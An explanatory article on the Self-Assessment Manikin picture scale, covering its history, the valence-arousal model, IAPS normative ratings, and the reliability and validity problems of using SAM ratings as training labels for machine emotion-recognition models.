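# The Self-Assessment Manikin as a source of valence and arousal labels for machine affect models

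## What the Self-Assessment Manikin is and how its ratings become labels

The Self-Assessment Manikin (SAM) is a picture scale on which people report their own emotional state by making one mark in each of three rows of drawn figures. The first mark records valence (also called pleasure), which is how pleasant or unpleasant the person feels. The second records arousal, how activated or calm they feel, and the third records dominance, how much in control they feel. The American psychologist Peter Lang devised the scale around 1980, and psychologists have since used it to record reactions to photographs, sounds, advertisements and pain. Betella and Verschure (2016), in *The Affective Slider*, counted more than 3,200 citations of the main paper on SAM.

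Affective computing, the field that builds machines to recognise emotion, adopted the scale from psychology. Its models learn from recordings of a person's heartbeat, sweat, brain activity, face or voice, each paired with a record of what the person felt, often a SAM rating. Researchers train a model on some of the ratings and test how closely its outputs match others, so a weakness in the ratings affects both the training and the test results.

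### Drawing the scale

Each row repeats a simple figure, a head and a body, five times, with one feature changing from one end to the other.

| Row | Figure at the low end (score 1) | Figure at the high end (score 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | Frowning | Smiling |
| Arousal | Sleepy | Wide awake, with a large burst in the middle of the body |
| Dominance | Very small | Very large |

A person puts an X on one of five figures or in one of the four gaps between them, which gives nine possible scores. Counting from the low end, the figures have odd scores and the gaps have even ones, so the middle figure is 5 and the gap between the fourth and fifth figures is 8. The printed version in Penn State's *Measuring and Manipulating Emotions*, an open textbook chapter, has small boxes in the gaps and runs from 9 on the left to 1 on the right, with the happiest face first. A screen version may run the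 other way, in which case merging data from the two without checking will reverse some of the ratings. The number of points also varies. Betella and Verschure list paper forms with five, seven or nine points and a computer program with twenty.

The rows contain no words, but it seems too generous to call SAM a "language-free, culture-free" tool, as the University of Jaén's web page for researchers, *IAPS Pictures*, does. The standard instructions are more than 500 English words long, and Betella and Verschure report that participants in their laboratory who had received those instructions still frequently asked what the drawings meant. A child who cannot read can point at a figure, but someone has to explain what the burst in the body stands for.

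### From adjective pairs to drawings

The three rows derive from an older, verbal method. In the 1950s the psychologist Charles Osgood asked people to rate words and things on scales between opposite adjectives, a technique he named the semantic differential. He analyzed the ratings with factor analysis, a statistical procedure that looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated answers, and repeatedly found three: evaluation (scales such as good–bad), potency (strong–weak) and activity (active–passive).

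Albert Mehrabian and James Russell, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, adapted the method to feelings because they wanted a short way to describe how places affect people's moods. Russell recalled in Emotion Researcher's *An Interview With Andrea Scarantino* (2016) that he spent his Christmas vacation of 1970 in Mexico taking slides of places that were relaxing, distressing, exciting or depressing. The two settled on pleasure, arousal and dominance, which correspond roughly to Osgood's evaluation, activity and potency. Their 1974 questionnaire had 18 adjective pairs, including unhappy–happy for pleasure and sleepy–wide awake for arousal, both of which are easy to recognise in Lang's drawings.

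Eighteen pairs are a burden for a long series of pictures. A participant who sees 60 pictures has to make 1,080 ratings, and the adjectives need translating for anyone who does not read English. Lang wanted three quick judgements per picture without words, which reduces the 1,080 ratings to 180. He and Margaret Bradley later tested the drawings against the adjective pairs in *Measuring emotion* (1994), the paper that most users of SAM cite. However, SAM takes only one rating per dimension, so a slip is not partly offset by other ratings, as it is when each dimension has several adjective pairs.

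### Two dimensions of feeling

Many machine learning datasets keep only valence and arousal, or treat dominance as an extra. The best-known argument that two numbers can describe much of affect, psychologists' general word for feelings and moods, comes from Russell's later work. Most psychologists of the time described affect with six to twelve independent factors, such as sadness, anxiety and anger. Russell (1980), in *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, argued that feelings instead lie around a circle in a plane. The horizontal axis runs from displeasure to pleasure and the vertical axis from sleepiness to arousal. The circle runs anticlockwise from pleasure (0°) through excitement (45°), arousal (90°), distress (135°), displeasure (180°), depression (225°), sleepiness (270°) and relaxation (315°).

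In an ideal circle of this kind, the correlation between two feelings in people's reports equals the cosine of the angle between them. Pleasure and excitement, 45° apart, would correlate at about 0.7. Pleasure and sleepiness, 90° apart, would not correlate at all, and pleasure and misery, 180° apart, would correlate at −1. Two coordinates, pleasure and arousal, are then enough to place any feeling on the circle.

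To test this, Russell had 36 students sort 28 emotion words into eight categories and then arrange the categories around a circle, with opposites facing each other. Ten students produced exactly the order he had predicted, and across all 36 the median correlation between a student's arrangement and the prediction was 0.80. The word "excited" came out at 48.6°, close to its predicted place. These sorting tasks show how people think about emotion words, which is not quite the same as how they feel. Russell also analysed 343 people's reports of their current state and again found support for the circle. But he supposed that people draw on their mental map of emotions when they report their own state, so some of the structure in the self-reports may come from that map.

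The valence-arousal plane also omits some aspects of emotion, as Russell acknowledged. Fear and anger sit close together on it because both are unpleasant and high in arousal, so someone who marks valence 2 and arousal 8 on SAM could be frightened or furious. Dominance ratings should help distinguish the two, since a frightened person typically feels less in control than an angry one. Russell told Emotion Researcher that he thinks of dominance as a person's judgement of their power relative to outside circumstances, whereas pleasure and arousal describe an internal state that can change without an outside cause. Betella and Verschure left dominance out of their digital scale, partly because its effects had been inconsistent across studies.

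The main alternative is to label emotions by name, for instance with the psychologist Paul Ekman's six: happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. *Affective Computing in Serious Games for Physical Rehabilitation*, a review of emotion recognition in therapeutic games, describes named categories and dimensions as the two principal models in affective computing. SAM uses dimensions but does not require ratings to fit Russell's circle. A participant may combine any of the nine valence scores with any of the nine arousal scores, which gives 81 possible answers. Some of these, such as 9 on both scales, would not fit on a strict circle.

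### Normative ratings and the International Affective Picture System

SAM spread through psychology together with the International Affective Picture System (IAPS), a library of over 1,000 colour photographs. Lang's centre at the University of Florida built the IAPS so that laboratories could provoke emotion with the same materials and compare their results. According to the University of Jaén, the subjects include household objects, seascapes, baby animals, erotic couples, funerals, dirty toilets and mutilated bodies.

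The library is useful because it comes with a table of ratings. *International affective picture system (IAPS)* (Lang, Bradley and Cuthbert, 2008) describes 18 studies of about 60 pictures each, in which groups of people rated the pictures. For every picture, the table gives the mean and standard deviation (how far individual ratings spread around the mean) for pleasure, arousal and dominance, for all raters together and for men and women separately. The means are called normative ratings, or norms. To study the effect of unpleasantness alone, a researcher can pick pleasant and unpleasant pictures with equal arousal norms, so that a difference in heart rate between the two sets does not simply reflect a difference in arousal.

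Norms reflect who gave the ratings and when. Betella and Verschure had 153 online volunteers rate IAPS pictures with SAM. The new average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the old norms for valence, but only 0.58 for arousal. Among the 204 pictures with the highest arousal norms, average arousal had dropped from 6.48 to 5.82. Betella and Verschure attributed this to desensitisation from seeing so many shocking images that the old ones are now less arousing.

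That may be right, but the comparison cannot separate it from other explanations. The new raters were mostly American and Indian adults, with an average age of 36, who viewed the pictures in a web browser. Each picture received only about eight new SAM ratings. When two sets of ratings agree imperfectly, the items rated highest in the first set also tend to score lower in the second, even if the public has not changed. Still, the old arousal norms may not describe today's viewers, a risk that is very small for the valence norms.

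### From a mark on paper to a training target

Suppose a participant watches a one-minute film clip in a laboratory, with electrodes on the scalp and a sensor on one finger. The equipment records brain activity, heart rate and how well the skin conducts electricity, which varies with slight changes in sweating. When the clip ends, SAM appears on the screen. The participant marks 7 for valence and 4 for arousal, which means the feeling was fairly pleasant and slightly on the calm side.

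The researchers store the minute of signals with the two numbers, which become its self-report labels, and do the same for every clip and every participant. DEAP, a widely used public dataset of people watching music videos, has this form. A model receives only the signals and has to predict the numbers. If it outputs 5.8 and 4.5, it is off by 1.2 on valence and 0.5 on arousal, and training adjusts the model's internal settings to reduce such errors across the training recordings. The researchers then test it on recordings kept out of training. The model never has access to the feeling itself, so all it can learn about how pleasant the clip was for this participant comes from the valence rating of 7.

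There is a second way to label the same recording. The researchers could ignore the participant's own marks and use the clip's normative rating, as psychologists do with IAPS pictures. Write $y_{ij}$ for the rating that person $i$ gives to clip $j$. The label for this person's response is $y_{ij}$ itself. The label for the stimulus is the average over all $n$ people who rated the clip:

$$\bar{y}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_{ij}$$

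If four more people watch the clip and mark valence at 8, 6, 6 and 3, the average with the first participant's 7 is 6. Under stimulus labels, all five recordings get the target 6, including the one from the person who disliked the clip and marked 3. If that person's body did react with displeasure, training will push the model to predict mild pleasure from signs of displeasure. Under response labels, each recording's target is its own participant's rating.

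The two kinds of label therefore give a model different tasks. Suppose a model recognised the clip from the signals, for example from the brain's response to its flicker, and always output 6. It would score perfectly against the stimulus label without detecting any difference between the five people. Its error against the response labels would average 1.2 points and reach 3 points for the person who disliked the clip. Stimulus labels suit a system that predicts how an audience will receive a film on average, but response labels, each based on a single mark by one person, are the relevant ones for a system meant to tell how an individual feels.

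Whichever label the researchers choose becomes the ground truth, meaning the values they treat as correct when they train or test the model. Despite the name, these values can be wrong. If a participant means to mark 5 but marks 7 by mistake, and the model outputs 5, the researchers will score the model's output as off by two points.

Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that is systematic rather than random error. If a set of ratings has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 4, and slips, wavering and guesswork account for 1 of that, the reliability is 3/4, or 0.75. What counts as systematic depends on the label. The disagreement between the person who marked 8 and the person who marked 3 is unwanted variation that averaging should remove from a stimulus label, but if the difference is genuine, it is what a model of response labels has to find.

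A rating is valid if it reflects what it is supposed to measure. A participant might see a photograph of a funeral, feel nothing in particular, and mark valence 2 because funerals are sad. If she sees the picture again a week later and marks 2 for the same reason, her ratings agree and a model could learn to predict them, but both are wrong as measures of how she felt.

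## What a nine-point rating can be said to measure

Researchers cannot check a SAM rating against the feeling itself, so they usually compare it with another kind of self-report. Bradley and Lang tested the scale this way in *Measuring emotion*.

### Agreement between SAM and the adjective pairs

Bradley and Lang showed 78 students 21 pictures that differed in pleasantness and intensity. They collected ratings with SAM on paper, SAM on a computer, and Mehrabian and Russell's 18 adjective pairs. Across the pictures, the correlations between SAM and the adjective pairs were 0.96 to 0.97 for pleasure and 0.94 to 0.95 for arousal. A researcher who needs average ratings of pictures therefore loses very little by replacing the six adjective pairs for each dimension with one row of drawings.

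SAM's dominance ratings correlated weakly with the adjective pairs, at 0.23 and 0.18 for its two versions. With 21 pictures, a correlation must reach about 0.43 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Dominance correlated much more strongly with SAM's pleasure ratings, at 0.86 and 0.79, so a picture's average pleasure rating accounted for 74% and 62% of the variation in dominance ratings.

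Bradley and Lang used a picture of a snake to explain the mismatch. A frightened viewer feels little control, but the snake seems to have plenty. An adjective pair such as "controlling–controlled" doesn't specify whose control to rate, so some viewers may have rated the snake's. SAM shows a human figure, which should lead viewers to rate themselves, so Bradley and Lang concluded that SAM may be closer to the viewer's personal response.

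This is plausible, but the numbers would look much the same if students who didn't understand the small and large figures had given the large one to the pictures they liked. Either way, dominance ratings of pictures add little to valence ratings. They could still help separate fear from anger in other settings, such as arguments or games, where people can feel bad and in control at once, as probably few people do when looking at a still photograph.

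The high correlations for pleasure and arousal compare picture ratings averaged over people. Averaging cancels much of the error in individual ratings, so the correlations do not show that any one student's 7 was accurate. Both methods also rely on self-report, so they can share a bias. If viewers rate kittens two points too high because kittens are supposed to be nice, they will probably do it with both the drawings and the adjectives, and the correlation will stay high. Comparing two forms of self-report also cannot show that either one tracks bodily responses.

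### What raters mean by arousal

A rating on SAM's nine-point arousal scale could measure intensity of feeling, bodily activation or wakefulness. The drawings do not settle which, since they combine a sleepy or wide-awake face with a burst inside the body. Suppose a man is exhausted after his father's funeral. His grief is very strong, but his heart is beating slowly and he can hardly keep his eyes open. He should mark 8 or 9 if arousal means intensity of feeling, but he might mark 3 if it means bodily activation, or 1 or 2 if it means wakefulness.

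Researchers give raters different definitions of arousal, and sometimes several at once. In *NEVi*, Schurig, Stender and colleagues (2026) collected 589 adults' ratings of 112 unpleasant video clips on a modified SAM. They described arousal as the level of "activation or intensity of the emotion experienced". The low end of their scale covered feeling relaxed, sluggish, dull or sleepy, and the high end covered feeling excited, frenzied, jittery or wide awake. A viewer who felt intensely sad and sluggish after a clip could therefore follow the instructions and mark either 2 for sluggishness or 8 for intensity.

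Other studies each give arousal a single meaning. *When Lights Can Breathe*, which tested how pulsing lights affect mood, describes SAM arousal as how intensely people feel. *Emotional Coherence Under Hypoxia and Aging*, a registered report (a study whose plan a journal reviews before the results are in), also uses the arousal rating as its main measure of how intensely people feel. *The Chieti Affective Action Videos database* (Di Crosta, La Malva and colleagues, 2020) instead defines arousal as the level of physiological activation. Its participants watched 15-second videos of actions such as sharpening a pencil, and then saw the instruction "Please rate the video based on arousal". A video has no physiology, so participants had to decide whether to rate their own bodily response or how exciting the action looked.

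*Placebo Effects on Stress, but Not on Pain Reports*, which did not use SAM, treats arousal as wakefulness. Its arousal items run from sleepy to awake and from tired to energetic, while separate stress items run from relaxed to tense and from calm to nervous. Someone exhausted and anxious would score low on arousal and high on stress. On the NEVi scale, the same person would have reason to mark a low number for being sluggish and a high one for being jittery.

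SAM's drawings at least avoid some unwanted meanings of the word "arousal". According to *Nencki Affective Word List (NAWL)*, which reports ratings of Polish words, the makers of an earlier German list used SAM's arousal figures because the German word for arousal, *Erregung*, has sexual connotations. They also cut the scale from nine points to five because participants in a pilot study had not used the points between the figures. If other raters also skip those points, a nine-point arousal scale records only five levels.

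Telling everyone to report on their body would not help much either. *From physiology to experience*, a paper on the concept of arousal, separates physiological arousal from experienced arousal and argues that even the first is not a single quantity. It involves the sympathetic and parasympathetic nerves, which control functions such as heart rate, as well as hormones and the immune system. These need not all rise together, so there is no single level of bodily activation for a person to report. A shared 1-to-9 range does not make arousal labels from different datasets comparable, so anyone who pools them should compare the instructions first.

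### Feeling bad and knowing that a picture is bad

Valence is also ambiguous. *Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Affective and Semantic Valence Among Women* gives the example of someone saying that a family photograph makes them happy, or that it is a happy photograph. The first statement is about the person and the second is about the photograph. A University of Haifa group around the psychologist Assaf Kron calls the first kind affective valence, the pleasantness of an emotional response, and the second semantic valence, a person's stored knowledge that something is good or bad.

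What people feel when they see a picture and what they know about its pleasantness are hard to tell apart because the two usually agree. Itkes, Kimchi and colleagues (2017), in *Dissociating Affective and Semantic Valence*, separated them by showing people the same pictures repeatedly. They reasoned that a feeling is a temporary reaction that should fade with repetition, whereas the knowledge that funerals are sad should not.

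Itkes and colleagues had fifty students rate 36 pleasant, unpleasant and neutral pictures, watch them fourteen more times without rating them, and then rate them again, mixed with 36 new ones. Half of the students received careful instructions to report only their feelings, while the other half rated how positive or negative the picture was. Both groups used separate 0-to-8 scales for positive and negative, and the researchers subtracted one rating from the other to get a score between −8 and 8.

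Even at the first viewing, the knowledge group's ratings of the pictures were more extreme than the feelings group's ratings of their own feelings. Pleasant pictures averaged 5.71 in the knowledge group and 3.51 in the feelings group, and unpleasant ones −4.75 and −3.68. By the sixteenth viewing, reported feelings had weakened for both kinds of picture, and so had some of the students' facial and heart-rate responses. The share of pleasant pictures that produced no reported feeling rose from 10% to 22%. In the knowledge group, ratings of pleasant pictures did not change reliably, and ratings of unpleasant ones became slightly more negative. New pictures brought the feelings back, so tiredness alone is unlikely to explain the decline.

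The students also did a reaction-time task in which they said "positive" for animals and "negative" for humans, or the reverse, whatever the mood of the picture. They answered about 33 milliseconds more slowly when the word clashed with the picture, for example when they had to say "positive" to an abused animal. This delay was no smaller for pictures they had seen sixteen times. It also did not shrink in a second experiment, with 30 new participants, that put the repetitions inside the task. Itkes and colleagues assumed that the delay reflects knowledge rather than feeling, and the result supports their account only if that assumption holds.

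In this study, ratings of feeling and ratings of knowledge correlated at 0.97 across pictures on first viewing, as high as the correlation between SAM pleasure and the adjective pairs. But changes in the feeling and knowledge ratings from first to last viewing correlated at only 0.19. Part of that drop is to be expected, because the knowledge ratings hardly changed. Two ratings can therefore correlate almost perfectly across pictures and still measure different things, which limits what the test of SAM against the adjective pairs can prove.

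The fading itself seems robust. *Letting Go of the Negative, Holding on to the Positive?* reports that people's emotional reactions to images also faded over ten viewings. They faded slightly faster for positive images, although the evidence for that difference was weak (p = 0.047).

*Semantic and Affective Representations of Valence* (Hamzani, Mazar and colleagues, 2019) compared three sets of instructions. Two explained the difference between feelings and knowledge about the stimulus, then asked for one or the other. The third asked for feelings without explaining the difference. Feelings reported after the explanation best predicted participants' bodily responses, reports of knowledge did worst, and feelings reported without the explanation came in between. SAM's usual instructions are closest to the third set, because they ask for feelings without warning people not to confuse them with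 knowledge. Typical SAM valence labels therefore seem likely to contain some knowledge about the stimulus, though the study does not give a percentage to subtract.

How much a rating reflects feeling rather than general knowledge should vary with the situation. Hamzani and colleagues draw on Michael Robinson and Gerald Clore's theory that people report a feeling when they have access to it and fall back on general knowledge when they do not. Access is poor when the feeling is weak or some time has passed. Laboratory pictures often evoke only weak feelings because ethics committees would not allow anything stronger, so much of the data for training affect models comes from conditions in which people can easily rely on knowledge instead. An instruction to "rate the video" makes this more likely. When a participant marks 2 from knowledge alone, their heartbeat shows no displeasure for a model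 to detect, but a model that receives the video could predict the 2 quite well without learning anything about the participant.

### Mixed feelings on a single line

SAM's valence row runs from unpleasant to pleasant with one neutral point in the middle, so moving towards one end always means moving away from the other. Psychologists call this a bipolar scale. The alternative is to use two unipolar scales, one for pleasure and one for displeasure, each starting at "none". Write $P$ and $U$ for the two ratings, from 0 to 8. If a person combines them into one SAM mark by weighing one against the other, the mark is

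$$V_{\text{SAM}} = 5 + \frac{P-U}{2}$$

A mother who watches her daughter leave for university might feel pleasure and displeasure at once ($P=6$, $U=6$). Someone looking at a blank wall might feel neither ($P=0$, $U=0$). Both should mark 5 on the valence scale, and no analysis of that number can recover the difference.

The arousal row might still distinguish the two. Hamzani and colleagues use a model in which valence is the difference $P-U$ and arousal is the sum $P+U$, so the mother has an arousal of 12 on a scale from 0 to 16 and the person at the wall has 0. The evidence for the model comes from experiments such as those in *How are you feeling?* (2013). Participants' valence ratings were largely separable from arousal when they used a bipolar valence scale, but when they used two unipolar scales, the sum of the two ratings was equivalent to the arousal they reported. The paper concludes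 that the familiar separation of valence and arousal may reflect how psychologists measure emotion more than how people experience it.

A little algebra shows where mixed feelings come in. For any two ratings,

$$(P+U)-|P-U| = 2\min(P,U)$$

If a person feels only pleasure or only displeasure, arousal equals the distance of valence from neutral, so the arousal row adds no information to the valence row. When both feelings are present, arousal exceeds that distance by twice the weaker one. For example, with pleasure $P=5$ and displeasure $U=4$, valence is 1, arousal is 9 and the excess is 8.

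The model, which treats arousal as the sum of pleasure and displeasure, fits some states badly. Someone lying in a warm bath, completely content, might report $P=7$ and $U=0$, which gives an arousal of 7. That is fine if arousal means intensity but strange if it means activation or wakefulness. Most people in that bath would choose one of SAM's sleepier figures. Whether the model is right therefore depends partly on which meaning of arousal the raters have in mind.

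It is also unclear how many mixed ratings reflect mixed feelings. *Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Affective and Semantic Valence Among Women* cites a later finding by Itkes and colleagues that ratings of pictures as both pleasant and unpleasant reflect relatively more knowledge and less feeling. A viewer may know that a photograph of a soldier's homecoming has a sad side without feeling sad. Two unipolar scales record both this kind of ambivalence and the emotional kind.

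The choice of scale affects research before anyone trains a model. *Are Valence and Arousal Separable in Emotional Experience* (2015) points out that researchers who select pictures by their IAPS norms already accept the bipolar model. A picture with an average valence of 5 could be bland, stir mixed feelings in each viewer, or please half the viewers and upset the rest.

Labels can also change what the valence row measures. *The sensory channel of presentation alters subjective ratings and autonomic responses*, a study of reactions to disgusting stimuli, describes its SAM ratings as running from 1, "not at all" pleasant, to 9, "extremely" pleasant. Taken literally, something revolting and a plain wooden spoon should both be rated 1, since neither is pleasant, and 5 no longer means neutral. Merging these scores with ordinary SAM valence would be a mistake.

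### How arousal ratings depend on valence ratings

In averaged IAPS ratings, very pleasant and very unpleasant pictures tend to have high arousal scores and neutral pictures low ones, so a plot of arousal against valence is roughly V-shaped. Valence and arousal are therefore related in these ratings, whereas Russell's circle treats them as independent. A linear correlation can be zero despite this relationship, because arousal falls as valence rises on one arm of the V and rises with it on the other.

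Kuppens, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2013), in *The Relation Between Valence and Arousal in Subjective Experience*, compared several possible shapes in eight datasets of between 80 and 1,417 people. For the average SAM ratings of 956 IAPS pictures, a lopsided V did well. With $v$ for the valence score minus 5 and $b$ for the arousal of a neutral picture, it was

$$\text{arousal} = \begin{cases} b + 0.79\,|v| & \text{if } v<0\\ b + 0.52\,|v| & \text{if } v>0 \end{cases}$$

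A picture with a valence of 2 is three points below neutral, so its predicted arousal is about 2.4 points higher than that of a neutral picture. At a valence of 8, the predicted rise is about 1.6 points.

Some form of V-shaped relation between valence and arousal fit best in seven of the eight datasets, but the relation was usually weak. The table gives the share of the variation in arousal that the best-fitting relation explained.

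| What people rated | Variation in arousal explained by valence |
|---|---|
| IAPS pictures, average SAM ratings | 34% |
| IAPS pictures, individual SAM ratings | 18% |
| 16 IAPS pictures balanced for valence and arousal | 9% |
| A remembered emotion | 8% |
| Current feelings | 6% |
| Modern art paintings | 3% |
| Feelings during daily life (two studies) | 1% each |

The highest figures may partly reflect the choice of pictures in the library. Kuppens and colleagues note that a V would appear even if valence and arousal were unrelated in people's minds, provided that the library had many exciting pleasant pictures and shocking unpleasant ones but few calm pleasant or dull unpleasant ones. The 16 balanced pictures were a check on this, and they were the exception, best fitted by a straight line with a slight upward slope instead of a V. Because there were only 16 pictures, rated with adjectives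 instead of SAM, this result does not show that the V comes entirely from the choice of pictures. A faint V also appeared in daily life, where nobody had selected the stimuli.

Individuals also differ widely from the average. When Kuppens and colleagues fitted a separate line for each of 264 students who had rated IAPS pictures with SAM, they found almost every possible relation between valence and arousal. Some of this variation will be error, but some follows personality and culture. In recall studies that they summarise, extraverts tended to feel pleasant when highly aroused, while people high in neuroticism tended to be highly aroused when they felt bad. In a comparison of five places, the V was steepest in Canada and Spain, shallower in Japan and Korea, and almost flat in Hong Kong. A very unpleasant rating is therefore reasonable evidence of high arousal in a Canadian sample but poor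 evidence in a Hong Kong sample.

These results count against the strict view that arousal is only the intensity of pleasure or displeasure. On that view, serenity could not be very pleasant yet calm, nor depression very unpleasant yet low in energy. But the results do not refute the sum model of *How are you feeling?*, because SAM does not record pleasure and displeasure separately. A loose V-shaped relation between valence and arousal ratings could come from mixed feelings, differences in how raters understand arousal, or careless marks, and a pair of SAM scores cannot show which.

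### The person as witness

Self-report is hard to replace with an objective measure because a feeling, in the everyday sense, is what a state is like for the person who is in it. If a sensor indicates fear and the person sincerely denies being afraid, the sensor may have picked up a real bodily reaction, but it is hard to see why its reading should outweigh the person's own account of how they feel. Anyone who claims that a certain pattern of sweat or heart rate means fear also has to explain how they know, and at some point the explanation usually relies on people who said they were afraid. Kuppens and colleagues justify their use of self-report more modestly, as currently the most feasible way to get at subjective experience.

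The strength of the defence depends on what an emotion is. *Piecing together the puzzle of emotional consciousness* (Engelen and Mennella, 2023) contrasts two views. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux holds that emotions are conscious feelings. On this view there are no unconscious emotions, so people cannot be wrong about which emotion they feel, and their reports are the gold standard, even though a report is not an exact readout of the experience. Other researchers think of an emotion as a brain state that produces behaviour, bodily changes and sometimes a reportable feeling. For them, the report is one sign among several, with no special authority, and a person can have an emotion without being able to report it.

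Even if LeDoux is right about people's knowledge of their own feelings, their ratings can still be wrong. A woman may know exactly how she feels and still read "arousal" as wakefulness, rate the picture instead of her own feeling, or have to combine two feelings into one number. Better instructions and a second valence scale could reduce these errors without improving her introspection. SAM also has an advantage over a list of emotion names. Engelen and Mennella describe people who can report the distress that comes with a racing heart but cannot identify it as fear. Such a person could give a usable valence rating but choose the wrong emotion name.

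Whether self-ratings are suitable labels depends on what the system is for. They are the closest available measure of how pleasant people find an experience. But a driver or a patient may not notice their own defensive reaction, so a truthful rating of "calm" can be the wrong label for a system meant to detect it.

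## Collecting the ratings

Much of what a SAM rating means depends on the instructions and practice items the experimenter chooses.

### Instructions and practice

The instructions should make clear whose feeling is being rated and when it occurred. In *Building bridges to emotion* (2026), Yousefi and Amani Rad had 300 Iranian adults rate 27 film clips. They asked participants to rate what they really felt during the film, not what others might expect them to feel or their mood that day. They also asked whether participants recognised the film, since someone who knows how a scene ends may react differently. Given Hamzani and colleagues' results, it would also help to explain that a scene can be sad without making the viewer sad.

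Participants also need to know what the ends of each row stand for. In *Does context matter in misophonia?*, a study of people who find certain everyday sounds unbearable, Siepsiak, Vrana and colleagues (2023) gave examples for each end. The pleasant end of the valence row covered both fun and rest. The high end of the arousal row covered both euphoria and rage, and the low end covered both calm and boredom. Mixing the examples makes it harder to confuse arousal with pleasure or distress.

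Technical headings on a SAM form seem to hinder more than they help. Sainz-de-Baranda Andujar, Gutiérrez-Martín and colleagues (2022), in *Gender biases in the training methods of affective computing*, asked 30 experts, mostly psychologists and communication researchers, to review a SAM questionnaire. Nine objected to the words "valence", "arousal" or "dominance", and two of them suggested "control" in place of "dominance". About two thirds of the experts wanted figures that were less masculine, more neutral or matched to the participant's sex.

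The team redrew the figures, and Schurig's group later used the new version for NEVi. Sainz-de-Baranda Andujar and colleagues report that the redrawn figures improved labelling, particularly among women. However, they judged improvement by closeness to experts' ratings of 12 emotions, which the experts had made with the new figures. This gives the new figures an advantage. Agreeing with experts about where joy belongs on the valence and arousal scales also doesn't show that people can report their own feelings accurately.

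Short labels at the ends of each row are an easier fix. Moura, Camilo and Luís (2021) added them in *As Strong as We Are United*, a study of women who had been treated for breast cancer, because earlier participants had struggled with the drawings, especially the dominance row. The labels need translating, which loses part of the advantage of a picture scale.

Yousefi and Amani Rad used two neutral films for practice, which familiarise people with the procedure but give them no reason to use the ends of the scale. In *AffectTracker*, a study of emotion ratings in virtual reality, Fourcade, Malandrone and colleagues instead trained participants on four IAPS pictures, one from each quarter of the valence-arousal plane. This seems better, because someone who has already rated a thrilling picture is less likely to give a 9 to the first mildly amusing clip.

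The experimenter can also check that participants understand the drawings. *Measuring affective symptoms of depression in aphasia* asked people with a language impairment what a row of faces represented, before they had seen the scale used with many questions. The same check takes about a minute with SAM, and it matters most for the arousal row.

### Misread figures and their replacements

Researchers often repeat that people misread SAM's arousal row, but there is little direct evidence for this. Toet, Kaneko and colleagues (2018) write in *EmojiGrid* that users often misinterpret the "explosion" in the figure's stomach, but they did not test this themselves. In one of the papers they cite, by Betella and Verschure, participants asked about the drawings in general. The experts in the Spanish study rated the arousal row highest, at 0.85 out of 1, compared with 0.78 for valence and 0.76 for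 dominance. But experts already know what arousal means, so they are poorly placed to judge whether others will understand the row.

Toet and colleagues showed that people can badly misread a verbal arousal scale. They had 136 Dutch adults rate 60 pictures of food, from pastries to rotten strawberries. One group used two sliders with verbal labels, and the arousal question was "How arousing is the presented image?" The other group used the EmojiGrid, a square with 17 cartoon faces around its edges and in its centre. The faces become more pleased from left to right and more intense from bottom to top, so a single click records both valence and arousal.

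The slider and grid groups' average valence ratings correlated at 0.97, but their average arousal ratings correlated at −0.47. On the sliders, arousal correlated with valence at 0.96, so rotten food was rated as hardly arousing. On the grid, both delicious and revolting food scored high on arousal. The slider group had probably taken "arousing" to mean something like "appetising". An earlier study with the same wording had found the same pattern for ten of the pictures.

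In a second experiment, Toet and colleagues asked about the intensity of the taste instead. The slider ratings now looked like the grid ratings, with high scores for both very good and very bad food. The slider's arousal ratings from the two experiments did not agree (intraclass correlation −0.08, where 1 is perfect agreement), while the grid's agreed closely (0.95). In a third experiment, people used the grid without being asked a question, and the ratings hardly changed.

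Toet and colleagues conclude that the grid is largely self-explanatory. It is less sensitive to wording, but people who ignored the question and matched faces to food would produce the same result. The experiments do not show that SAM is worse. To check that their faces conveyed the right level of arousal, the team had 28 students rate them with SAM. The average ratings correlated at 0.92 with the intended order, so the students seem to have understood the arousal row well enough. The EmojiGrid is still a reasonable choice for food, and *Affective rating of audio and video clips using the EmojiGrid* extends it to sounds and films.

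Another option is to replace the drawings with photographs. In *HDRPS+* (2025), Liu, Wang and colleagues describe a scale for workplaces where some employees read poorly. People see three photographs on one theme, such as three tigers, and choose the one that best matches how pleasant they feel. They then do the same with three photographs for arousal. In China, 442 people used both this scale and SAM on their phones once a day for a week. The two scales correlated at 0.63 for valence and 0.52 for arousal.

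These figures are modest for instruments meant to measure the same thing. Timing may explain part of the gap, since participants used the photographs to rate their day and SAM to rate the current moment. The photographs may also change the mood they measure. Participants rated this influence at 3.36 on average, where 3 meant "moderately affected" and 4 "slightly affected", so Liu and colleagues' statement that the scale does not materially influence mood seems generous. HDRPS+ has three options per dimension, which suits a long diary study better than labelling individual clips.

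Liu and colleagues also noticed that people gave more extreme arousal ratings on SAM than with the photographs. They suggest that some people read the arousal row as running from relaxed to tense, and others from tired to energetic. A person who wants to look good would then give a low rating on the first reading and a high one on the second. This is speculation, but it fits the variety of definitions of arousal that researchers use.

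### Five points, nine points or a slider

Nine points allow finer distinctions than five if participants use the gaps between the figures, but they may not make ratings more reliable. Five points are easier to explain and fit better on a phone. Nine is the safer choice for a researcher who is unsure, because they can reduce nine points to five later but cannot recover distinctions they did not record. Liu and colleagues reduced the scores for some of their photographs by grouping them as 1–2, 3–4, 5, 6–7 and 8–9, which counts every mark in a gap as the more extreme of the two neighbouring figures.

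Betella and Verschure's Affective Slider replaces a scale's separate points with two sliders, one for pleasure and one for arousal, with a simple face at each end. To test it, they recruited 400 paid volunteers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small tasks, and assigned half to the sliders and half to SAM. Each volunteer rated 60 pictures drawn at random from the IAPS, with the picture on one side of the page and the scale on the other. They randomized which side each appeared on and whether pleasure or arousal came first, to stop people from answering automatically.

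Betella and Verschure then excluded 91 people who had not finished, had submitted too many ratings, had taken part twice or had used a very small browser window. Of the 309 who remained, 153 had used SAM and 156 the sliders. The exclusions removed almost a quarter of the sample, a loss worth planning for in any online study.

Across 1,178 pictures, average slider and SAM ratings had a rank correlation of 0.852 for pleasure and 0.860 for arousal. Each average came from only about eight people, and different people used the two scales, so the averages would differ somewhat even if the scales worked identically. The sliders therefore look like a good substitute when a study needs averages. But the correlations would be just as high if everyone set the slider a point higher, so they don't show that the two scales give the same values. Anyone mixing the two kinds of label should first compare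 their averages.

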